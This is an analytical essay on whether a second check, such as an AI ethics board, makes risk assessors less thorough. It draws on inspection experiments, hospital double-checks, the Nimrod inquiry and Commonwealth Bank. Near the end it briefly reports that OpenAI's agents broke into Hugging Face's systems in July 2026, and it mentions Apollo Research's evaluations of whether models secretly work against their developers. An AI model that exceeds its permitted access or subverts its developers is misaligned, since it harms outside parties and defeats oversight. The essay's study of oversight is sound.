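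The pairs again did well, finding 67% of the targets in the last block. Cymek's benchmark for two independent inspectors, 62.79%, uses the average of people working alone over all four blocks. For the last block alone it would be 58.6%, so her comparison slightly understates the pairs' advantage. However, she calculated the pairs' score by combining the targets found by a real first inspector with those found by a second inspector who had never seen that person's marks. In practice, the second inspector would have seen the marks of someone who found fewer than half of the targets, and might have worked harder as a result.

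These gains are unusual. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one. The difference may depend on how much a single person leaves undone. A diligent operator can verify nearly every diagnosis in the simulated plant, so a partner has little to add, whereas Cymek's inspectors missed 60% of the targets when working alone. Similarly, one person leaves more undone when searching for hazards that nobody has thought of than when working through a catalogue of known ones.

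### Which checker leans on the other

These researchers found loafing only in the second person in a sequence of checks. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier worry about the first, which here is the team, but on this evidence the more likely problem is that the ethics board will rely on the team.

The board in the example works in nearly the same conditions as the second inspectors who did less. Its seven members see the team's findings before they form their own view, and they have reason to think highly of the team. Blinding would be difficult because the board cannot review an assessment it isn't allowed to see. Blinding is imperfect even where the rules require it. German nuclear safety standards require two independent manual ultrasonic tests of certain reactor components, one by the plant owner and one by an authorised inspector. Bertović notes that the two inspectors often know each other and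 that both probably know the results of the previous inspection.

If only the board checks less thoroughly, it wastes money but cannot do net harm by the break-even formula. As long as the team finds 80 of every 100 serious flaws, at most 20 can escape, however little the board does. But the team can then do less only within a narrower margin, because a lower q raises the break-even point. The worst case is that both do less, the team because it trusts the board's standing and the board because it trusts the team's expertise.

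The model of effort in the previous section does not explain why the first inspectors in the blinded experiment kept working. A first inspector suffered nothing when the partner caught a missed target, so B was zero and the model predicts less effort. But the inspectors also suffered almost nothing when a target escaped, and with L near zero the model predicts that nobody would search at all. They presumably searched because the experimenter had asked them to. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how a team responds when a release date is at stake, since the inspectors were working for an hour out of politeness.

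### What small, short experiments can reveal

Cymek chose her sample sizes to detect large differences between groups, so a result of "no significant loafing" doesn't rule out a moderate amount. Her published averages and test statistics allow a rough estimate of the difference between first inspectors and people working alone. In the blinded experiment, the 95% confidence interval runs from no difference to first inspectors finding 1.8 more targets per block. In the non-blinded experiment, it runs from 0.3 fewer to 2.0 more. A large drop among first inspectors is therefore unlikely in this task. However, 0.3 targets out of nine is about three percentage points, and a drop of just over two points can cancel the benefit of a sanity check for a team that finds 80% of risks alone.

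A laboratory experiment is unlikely to detect a drop that small. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of flaws found from 80% to 77.8%, each group would need more than 5,000 independent opportunities to find a flaw. The 20 people who inspected alone in Cymek's blinded experiment had 720 opportunities in total.

More participants would not fix the other limitations. Cymek's inspectors could save only a second or two per image by checking less carefully, and they still had to sit through all 320, whereas the eight engineers can save ten working days by leaving out nine languages. The inspectors also had a fixed set of images, while a team assessing a language model decides for itself when it has looked hard enough. None of the experiments on sequential checks varied what the first person believed about the second, although a false belief about q causes most of the harm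 in the model.

Assessing risks also takes more judgement than spotting a letter. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to identify misrouted trains. Participants were more accurate when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. They were also more accurate when partners checked independently than when they checked together. The study compared two kinds of double-check, so it doesn't show whether either kind made people less careful than they would have been alone. It does suggest a board whose members talk an assessment through with the team may catch less than one that first forms its own view.

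Loafing may be worse at work than in the laboratory. Cymek also co-wrote *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a study of people who inspected parts after a robot had already checked them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, her co-author Linda Onnasch says that people tend to lose much more motivation in longer, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. The article adds that people in a laboratory know that someone is watching them. These expectations are reasonable, but Cymek says in the same article that researchers still need to test them in real workplaces. The growing gap in the 2016 experiment is consistent with them, though that session lasted less than an hour.

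### When a reviewer makes people more careful

A second check might also make people work harder, as Bunn suggested about guards. In Cymek's non-blinded experiment, first inspectors who knew that a partner would see their marks spent 17% longer on each image than people working alone, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072).

Psychologists have studied this mainly as accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to someone. *The social context of accountability* reports a study of people who rated job performance and expected a supervisor to review their ratings. It starts from earlier evidence that accountability in ambiguous situations makes people think harder. But Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, treats it as an open question when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference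 and when it makes bias worse.

Accountability can go wrong when people work for the reviewer's approval. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about the text of an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. An assessing team might likewise spend another week on the wording of the sixty pages to satisfy its board while still testing only three languages, without changing its detection rate.

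The effect of a second check therefore depends largely on what the reviewer can see. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how organisations evaluate employees, distinguishes judging people on how they worked from judging them on how things turned out. It reviews experiments that favour judging people on how they worked, but also points out blind spots in that research. A board that reads the raw test logs can hold a team to account for how it worked, but a board with only a polished summary and three hours can judge little besides the summary. A sanity check therefore probably gives a team less reason to be thorough than a full review would.

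The experiments on individual feedback fit this reading. People who shared the monitoring task stopped loafing when they expected someone to look at a record of what they had individually checked. I would give this finding more weight than the general literature on accountability because researchers had already measured loafing in the same task.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals offer the largest body of evidence from real work. Many require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies of the practice, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined harm to patients.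 The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that two checks are better than one.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, agreed that good studies were lacking but argued that hospitals should keep using double-checks judiciously. Some older evidence supports this. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two, a fall of 29%. If the nurses knew in advance whether a colleague would check their work, that figure already reflects any loss of care from expecting a second check. The researchers doubted, though, that such a small difference mattered clinically.

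In a much more detailed study published after the review, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses made an independent check for only 36 of them (1%). For 92.5% they made a primed check, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other. Where the rules required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses made one, but the difference was not significant, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher.

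The result was different when nurses could choose whether to double-check. They did so for about a quarter of the other 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked. Perhaps nurses ask for a second opinion when they have a real doubt, and then both of them pay attention. More careful nurses may also ask more often, and it is hard to separate these explanations in an observational study. A board might see a similar difference between questions that a team chooses to bring to it and reports that a procedure requires.

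Other studies show that required checks can be incomplete or fail to stop errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations of nurses on children's wards, describes primed checks as "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that could still have been caught at the double-check reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

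Most of this evidence concerns q. It suggests that a second check can be nearly useless even when the paperwork records it as done. A team might come to overestimate its board in the same way. There is much less evidence about whether the first nurse took less care. Studies that compare checked and unchecked doses on the same ward could miss this effect, because a nurse used to being backed up may prepare every dose a little less carefully, including those that nobody checks. To detect it, researchers would have to compare first checkers before and after a hospital introduces the rule, or on wards with and without it.

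The evidence on first checkers comes mainly from what nurses report. Cymek cites interview studies suggesting that double-checking may reduce individual responsibility and effort and encourage deference to authority. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of how well nurses keep to the rule. Ten examined why nurses skip or shorten the check, and the reasons included interruptions, high workload, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. The reviewers warn that a double-check may shift responsibility between the two nurses and make each less attentive when their roles are unclear. The concern about ethics boards is similar, and the effect has not been measured in either setting.

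### AI and software teams

None of these experiments or hospital studies involved people who build AI systems or assess their risks. The nearest work on AI, *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, discusses a different kind of reliance, in which people follow a machine's recommendations without thinking them through. They resemble the second inspector who trusts the marks on the screen, and board members could do the same if they use an AI system to summarise a long assessment.

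Code review would be a better comparison. Many software teams require a colleague to read each change before it goes into the product, and they keep a record of every version. A researcher could count the defects in code when developers first submit it, and compare teams that have just introduced compulsory review with teams that have not. The first submission corresponds to p', and most companies that develop AI systems already have the records to measure it.

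## What happened in organisations that added a second reviewer

Official inquiries show how second checks work in real organisations, but they give a biased view because they are commissioned only when a check has failed. For each case, it helps to ask who had the first duty to assess the risks, what the second reviewer could see, and whether the first party did less than it should have. It is harder to establish whether the first party did less because of the second reviewer or because of haste, cost or incompetence, and the evidence in the cases below is mostly insufficient to tell.

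### The safety case for the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry into the loss and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, he recalled that fuel had reached hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and no automatic extinguisher covered.

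In his executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he traces the fire to design flaws that manufacturers introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The best chance to find them came between 2001 and 2005, when three organisations worked on a safety case for the aircraft. The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, which included listing and assessing the hazards. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the contract, accepted the work and completed the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

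BAE Systems identified the hazard that probably destroyed XV230 but never properly assessed it. This was Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipes. The company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards, including H73, were in both groups, so the total left unfinished was below 70%. For many of the open hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation that someone should do further work.

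The second reviewers had BAE Systems' reports on this work. Haddon-Cave found that the project team did not read them carefully and that QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. QinetiQ also sent a badly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong.

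Even a sanity check would probably have shown that the work was unfinished, because anyone can see without engineering knowledge that a large share of the hazards have no rating. Deciding how dangerous H73 was required analysis, and the project team got that wrong when it tried. QinetiQ signed off without doing even a sanity check. In the formula, a reviewer who reads nothing has a q of zero, so any drop in the first party's thoroughness leaves the organisation worse off than with no reviewer.

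BAE Systems did less than the task required. Haddon-Cave describes both phases of its work as badly planned and rushed, but he does not show that the company would have worked harder if nobody had been due to review the result. His main explanation is that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so they treated the safety case as paperwork. That assumption would have made their search for risks half-hearted even without a later review.

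BAE Systems' concealment of the gaps is also evidence against the simplest version of the concern, in which a team leaves flaws for the reviewer to find. If the company had been relying on the project team or QinetiQ to find the gaps, it would have had good reason to point them out. Hiding them makes more sense if it wanted approval without scrutiny, much as a team might value a board's signature as protection from blame. But a contractor might equally hide unfinished work just to complete a contract.

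There is much better evidence that the reviewers relied on BAE Systems. Haddon-Cave writes that the company's behaviour gave the project team and QinetiQ a false sense of security, and that the project team "outsourced its thinking". The second inspectors in Cymek's non-blinded experiment also did less after seeing a partner's work, but they still looked at the images themselves.

### Who had the first duty

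One could also argue that the Ministry of Defence was the first party from the start. Its people flew the aircraft, and a safety case is supposed to be the operator's own work. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* takes this principle partly from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Cullen wrote that a safety case is how an operator demonstrates to itself that its activities are safe.

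On this view, the project team had the first duty, handed it to the contractor, BAE Systems, and stopped thinking about it. This is the closest the Nimrod case comes to evidence that one party did less because another was involved. But BAE Systems was there to do the work, not to check what others had done, as an ethics board does. The comparison fits best where an AI company asks its board to write part of the risk assessment, or hires a contractor to write it and has its own engineers sign the result.

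Even then, cost-cutting offers a rival explanation. A defence review in 1998 had set off years of reorganisation, and the part of the ministry that supported aircraft in service was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an account by a safety specialist who met Haddon-Cave during the inquiry, reports more than 900 cost-saving initiatives there, as well as the project team's heavy workload and the growing demands of military operations. *XV230 Chapter 13*, which covers these years in Haddon-Cave's review, describes how the ministry outsourced more and more work that uniformed staff had traditionally done.

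These pressures directly affected the ministry, so they help explain why the project team read so little. They explain less about the quality of the contractor's work. To find out whether an independent adviser made either party less careful, someone would have to compare the Nimrod safety case with others from the same period that were prepared without one.

The inquiry had limits as evidence. The London Review of Books notes that it had no statutory powers, worked in the ministry's own buildings and borrowed some of the ministry's staff. Its conclusions still seem frank, since Haddon-Cave named and criticised ten people, eight of them for their part in the safety case.

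He recommended that the ministry bring safety cases back in-house, call them "Risk Cases" and make them shorter and more relevant. He also wanted to keep a second check, through an independent airworthiness authority. The Military Aviation Authority later accepted recommendations that included giving it a role in endorsing safety at important stages of a programme and before an aircraft is registered. Its manual still gives the first duty to the operator. Moving the work back in-house did not solve every problem, since the authority also found that safety cases were too often just a store of evidence with no coherent argument.

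### Blindfolds in British banks

The British Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after the scandal over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate used in contracts worldwide. The commission's report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), considered how senior bankers had escaped responsibility. According to New Statesman's *Five questions answered* (2013), the commission found that executives realised that ignorance would protect them from punishment, and "promptly donned the blindfolds". When they could not claim ignorance, they argued that everyone had taken part in the decision, so no individual was to blame. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects stabbed the victim.

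Choosing not to look for risks can protect a team from blame even when there is no second reviewer. The eight engineers who test a safety filter in three languages can truthfully say later that they did not know it failed in a fourth. If the company punishes people only for dangers they knew about, the team's loss from an escaped flaw, L in the model of effort, is small whenever the team has not looked for it, and adding a careful board would not change that.

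The Orient Express defence depends on having several parties to blame, and a board that approves a release gives everyone else one more. Approval could therefore make teams less careful by spreading the blame. The commission, though, was writing about executives who made decisions together, and it judged their motives without measuring their work. Its remark gives a reason to expect less care when responsibility is shared, but it does not show how much less care anyone took because a risk department was there to check.

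### How work moved to the risk function at Commonwealth Bank

A case from Australia more closely resembles the relationship between an assessing team and a board. In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the country's banking regulator, announced an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank after a series of scandals, including breaches of anti-money-laundering rules. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, examined how the bank made decisions and managed its risks. They interviewed directors and staff, surveyed employees and read internal papers, but did not investigate each scandal in detail.

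The bank used the three lines model. Business units, such as the one that sold home loans, were the first line, and a separate risk function was the second. The bank had tried for several years to make the model work. It let each unit adapt the model to its own needs, but often did not document how the unit's version worked.

Laker and colleagues found that business units did not consistently take responsibility for their risks. In the first half of 2017, the bank found that risk staff in the home loan business were reviewing files, verifying information and making credit decisions, all of which the business unit should have done itself. A wider review in late 2017 and early 2018 found the same problem in several other units. The panel concluded that this made responsibility less clear and left the risk function less time to review and challenge.

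So the first party did less of its own work, and the second reviewer did more of it. The second check then disappears, even though nobody decided to remove it. Suppose a business unit would find 80% of the serious flaws in its loan files. If risk staff do that work instead, equally well, they also find 80%, and nobody checks for the rest. The bank pays for two teams but gets one check, so 20% of the flaws go undetected, as they would if it had no risk staff.

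The panel's chapter on risk management does not establish whether business units stopped verifying files because risk staff were doing it, or whether risk staff started because the units had left the work undone. The second possibility would still be a problem, but the second check would not have caused the units to slacken. The examples also do not show whether the units became less careful with the tasks they kept.

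The panel had other explanations for weak risk management. The bank's financial success had made people complacent, and until the money-laundering case, poor results for customers had little effect on senior managers' pay. Managers who lose little when a risk materialises have little reason to look for it, whoever checks afterwards. The instructions were also unhelpful. One internal guide to operational risk (the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems) ran to 119 pages, and one employee said new policies were simply "thrown out there".

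The bank's risk function had to approve new products and the business units' regular assessments of their own controls. Most changes to existing operations did not need its approval, even when they materially altered the bank's risks, though it was supposed to review and challenge them. The business units' chief risk officers reported mainly to the bank's central risk officer, but also to the executives whose units they were checking. APRA had already said in 2015 that it saw no evidence of strong challenge from the risk function.

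New products need approval but comparable changes to existing operations do not, which suggests a test that the panel's chapter does not report. If people in the business units rely on approval, they should prepare their assessments less thoroughly for new products than for those changes. The bank could have had an outsider reassess a sample of each without knowing which was which. The two groups would not match perfectly, since new products may get more attention anyway, but the comparison would be better evidence about slackening than another account of who was responsible for what.

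The panel told the bank to make its business units take primary ownership of risk. The bank had already begun this work, and in February 2018 it moved both tasks and staff from the risk function to its retail business, which left the retail risk team considerably smaller. Moving the staff matters because a unit that gets its old duties back without the people to carry them out will probably hand them over again.

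In response to the findings, APRA required Commonwealth Bank to hold an additional A$1 billion in capital, as Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018) reports, and accepted a legally enforceable undertaking from it (APRA, 2018). Commonwealth Bank now says that it has addressed all 35 of the panel's recommendations, but its account includes no measure of how thoroughly the business units assessed their risks before and after the changes.

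### Research ethics committees

The closest equivalents to an AI ethics board are the committees that universities and hospitals have long used to review research on people. Researchers have the first duty to consider whether a study is ethical. The committee normally reads a written plan before the study starts, so it can question what the researchers propose but cannot see what they will do when something unexpected happens.

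A researcher who assumes approval settles the ethical questions may stop thinking about them just when the committee can no longer help. The computer security researchers who liked sharing responsibility with a review board might do this, though without a board some of them might hardly have considered ethics at all.

A study could test this by comparing how often researchers notice and report new ethical problems after a committee approves their project with how often they do so in similar projects outside its remit. A lower rate after approval would suggest that researchers rely on the committee, unless the committee had already removed the problems.

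### Warning signs that recur

Unfinished work in an approved document is the easiest sign to look for. A careful reader could have counted the unrated entries in the Nimrod's hazard list. An ethics board with only three hours could first ask how many hazards the team has not rated, and refuse to discuss anything else until it has an answer. This question would not uncover hazards missing from the list, but in the Nimrod's case it would have exposed H73.

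A second sign is that reviewers have begun to do the first party's work. At Commonwealth Bank, people might easily have mistaken this for diligence, since the risk staff were busy verifying files. On an AI ethics board, it might begin when a member drafts a report's missing section on the manipulation of lonely users to help the team. This would improve the report, but the team might leave that section blank next time, and the board would not be well placed to criticise a colleague's work.

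Such organisations also tend to measure whether paperwork is done on time. Until August 2017, Commonwealth Bank's statement of how much risk it would accept contained five measures of operational and compliance risk. One tracked how many incidents staff had failed to record within five business days, and another how quickly the bank notified regulators of significant breaches. A unit could do well on both while its risks grew. The bank then introduced better measures, but some combined many risks into one figure. Laker and colleagues warned that a crucial risk rated "Very High" could be hidden by a total that looked acceptable.

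The Nimrod safety case had a similar weakness. According to Human Factors 101, Haddon-Cave called it an "archaeological" exercise because the people who wrote it gathered old documents to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. An AI company would make the same mistake if it judged its assessments by whether the team delivered sixty pages on time.

A long run without disaster should also make a board more suspicious of its own approvals. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and Commonwealth Bank had suffered no large losses from the risks it was neglecting. Such a record gives the first party and the reviewer the same reason to relax, so p' and q can fall together. It also leads people to discount warnings. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Nobody considered what this meant for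 the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. A board can check for the same habit by asking what the team changed in its assessment after the last near miss, and what the board changed in its own review.

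## Deciding what the board checks and telling teams what it does not

### How many hours the board has

A board must know how much it can check before it tells teams what it will check. Suppose a company busier than the one in the example so far releases four models or major updates a month, and its ethics board has eight members who each give two hours a week. That leaves 16 hours of board time per release. The assessing team spends perhaps 400 hours on each release, so the board has 4% as much time as the team. If all eight members read a sixty-page report at two minutes a page, they use all 16 hours before discussing it.

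Schuett and colleagues distinguish between board members who work full-time (around 40 hours a week), those who work part-time (15 to 20 hours a week), and those who work only an hour or two a week or as needed. They also give the size and schedule of several real boards. The table below shows how much time those boards would have if they had to review four releases a month. It assumes that each meeting lasts eight hours and that members do no board work between meetings.

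| Board | Members | Time commitment | Hours per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 8 | Two hours a week | 16 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | Part-time | 330–440 |
| Google's former advisory council | 8 | Four meetings a year (planned) | About 5 |
| Axon's former ethics board | 11 | Two meetings a year | About 4 |

Only Meta's board would have time to repeat the team's work. Its members reportedly earn six-figure salaries, while Axon paid each member of its board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. But Meta's board decides what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, not which models are safe to release.

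Adding members to a board helps little unless they divide the work, for example by leaving releases to a small committee. Schuett and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a board with more cases should have more members, but if everyone reads every report, sixteen people find little more than eight do.

Even full-time reviewers may have too little time. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, roughly the access its own risk assessors have. Six people working full-time have 240 hours a week, fifteen times as many as the board in the example. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who still objected that "Six people cannot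 audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, but he bases this on his experience of security audits and has no data on METR's work.

### What the board can do with them

A sanity check is the option that takes the least work. It suits a board with no access to test data, as long as the teams know that the board does nothing more.

A board can also redo a sample of the team's work. Suppose a team reports safety-filter results for twelve languages but tested only three properly, running just a handful of prompts in each of the others. If the board picks two languages at random and repeats the tests, it has a 95% chance of picking at least one that the team neglected. If the team neglected only one language, the chance falls to 17%. A small sample is therefore good for detecting a general decline in care, which matters most to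 a board worried about slackening, but poor for finding an isolated flaw. Repeating the team's tests also can't reveal a hazard that nobody listed. The board should choose the sample after the team submits its report, because otherwise the team could test only the chosen languages well.

A full independent assessment would avoid both problems, but it would take this board more than six months per release, since the team needs 400 hours for an assessment and the board has 64 a month. Schuett and colleagues suggest a board could commission an outside audit or a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes an agreement that gives some idea of how much work this takes. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for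 four months to assess four claims. One claim is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. If the six work full-time, that is roughly 4,000 hours, or a thousand per claim.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. Even a part-time board could choose one claim per release, such as "the filter blocks requests for malicious software in all twelve languages", and look for a counterexample. The team needs to know that this check tells the board nothing about the other claims.

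Finally, the board could leave individual assessments alone and review how the company manages risk in general. According to Schuett and colleagues, it could check whether the company follows regulations, standards and its own policies, and interview people whose jobs involve risk. The example board has 192 hours for this in three months. No release would then carry the board's approval, so no team could treat approval as a substitute for its own tests, an advantage Schuett and colleagues do not mention. However, they warn that most ethics board members lack the specific expertise for this work and that a part-time board may not have time to do it properly. Internal audit normally does it, so the board adds little at a company with an internal audit function and much more at one without.

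A board with 16 hours per release can do little more than read the report and check a small sample each time. If three of the four monthly releases are minor, it could instead spend all 64 hours on the fourth, as long as it tells the other three teams that nobody on the board will look at their work. If it says nothing, those teams may assume the board has approved their releases.

The board also has to decide at what stage to check a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises testing only the finished model shortly before release. A model can do harm during internal use, and many risks depend on the monitoring and procedures around it. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier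 in development. A board that meets only before public releases should therefore tell teams that it does not check training or internal use.

### Looking before reading

People who see a colleague's findings before they search tend to search less, as Cymek's second inspectors did. A board has to know about the system it is reviewing, but it can spend the first half hour of the review without seeing the team's conclusions.

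To make this possible, the team submits a separate two-page description of the model, its users, and the tools and permissions it will have. The description leaves out hazards and ratings. Each member who hasn't seen the report then writes down, alone, which hazards they would expect and what evidence would reassure them. The secretary collects the lists before anyone opens the report. If five of seven members list "manipulation of lonely users" and the team's catalogue doesn't mention it, the board has found a gap it might easily have missed by reading the catalogue first.

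Sixteen hours could be spent like this:

| Step | Members | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the submission is complete | 1 | 1 |
| List expected hazards without seeing the report | 7 | 3.5 |
| Read the whole report and compare it with the lists | 2 | 4 |
| Examine the raw results of a random sample of tests | 2 | 3.5 |
| Discuss and decide | 8 | 4 |

The member who checks completeness has to open the report and so doesn't write a list. Members should take turns at the longer jobs. Three and a half hours is enough to go through the logs of two or three tests, but the board needs someone else's staff if it wants to rerun a large test. One weakness of the lists is that members without technical knowledge may write down the same general worries every time, and a team that notices will learn to include a paragraph on each.

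In 2024 OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief its Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee appears to start with the company's view. Members who want an independent view of what to worry about would have to form it before the briefing.

### Naming an owner for each risk

The most important expectation to write down is who owns each risk. The owner should be a person rather than a department, because a department can be responsible for a hazard without anyone in it working on it. In the example, one engineer would own how well the safety filter performs in all twelve languages, another would own the risk that lonely users are manipulated, and the board would own neither.

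The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar distinction. It asks signatories that develop the most capable models to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance. Under this scheme, an ethics board that checks assessments would provide assurance and could not also own the risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU code, assigns responsibility at a much higher level. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework refers readers to another document for more detail on deployment decisions. Its division of responsibility may be enough for a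 regulator who needs to know which company to hold liable, but it doesn't tell an engineer whether the last nine languages are her job. OpenAI may have more detail internally that this public summary leaves out.

The names of people responsible for hazards can go out of date. OpenAI's framework lists the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news report. No duty was necessarily lost, but after such a reorganisation someone should check that each listed hazard has an owner who knows about it.

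OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training come closer to what a board would need. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by the journalist 卜, the senior leader in charge of a training run is directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. Another team member looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can stop the run. OpenAI said it was still putting these recommendations into practice.

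The duty to respond is the best part of this scheme, because it returns each problem to the people responsible for it. An ethics board could do the same by sending the team questions instead of corrections. But the scheme also gives the team more people to rely on, and each leader with a veto might assume that the others have read the case more closely. OpenAI could use its own records to find out whether the scheme makes teams more or less careful.

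### What a complete submission contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context". An assessment of a model as a chatbot doesn't cover the same model once it has permission to run programs on a customer's computer. A submission should therefore start by stating who will use the system and what it can do.

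For each hazard, the team should give the owner's name, a rating with reasons, the tests it ran, a link to the raw results, and the tests it decided not to run and why. In the earlier example, the team wrote that its filter had held up "in several languages". If the form had fields for the number of languages tested, the number supported and the number of prompts per language, the team could not have answered so vaguely. If it had tested only three of twelve supported languages, a sanity check would catch the gap.

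The team should also state what would make its conclusion invalid. OpenAI commits in its framework to documenting the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. For the safety filter, these might include a thirteenth language or a new way of getting round it.

A hazard belongs in the submission even if no good test for it exists. OpenAI writes that it is in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation, and that monitoring after release often suits that risk better than testing beforehand. This disclosure is useful to a reviewer, who might otherwise assume that somebody has already measured the problem.

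The board then needs the right to return an incomplete submission without discussing it. One member can check the form in an hour and send the report back if any hazard lacks an owner, a rating or a link to results. The board shouldn't fill the gap itself, as the risk staff did at Commonwealth Bank. If the team submits its report a week before the release, as in the original example, everyone knows that the board can't return it without delaying the launch. The right would be more credible if the report were due three weeks before the release and the release moved when the team resubmitted late.

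Employees should also know what they may show the board. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked with outside evaluators. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, that fear and unclear rules weaken third-party scrutiny. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public statements don't settle who is right. But if employees are unsure whether they may show a reviewer a test log, many will show only the finished report, and the board will be able to do only a sanity check even if it has time for more. A list of the data, logs and discussions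 that any employee may share with the board would remove that doubt. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

### Saying what nobody examined

METR's reports are a good model for a board that wants to describe its limits. METR (2026) reviewed only one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the risk from models that automate research and development, and names that section in the opening sentence of its summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* lists the evidence the evaluators used from their earlier review, including a version of the report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The evaluators try to indicate where their conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't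 see.

An undated approval can seem to cover everything that happens later. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the dates of its assessment as 16 February to 16 March. An engineer at one of these companies can therefore see that METR did not examine a model finished in April.

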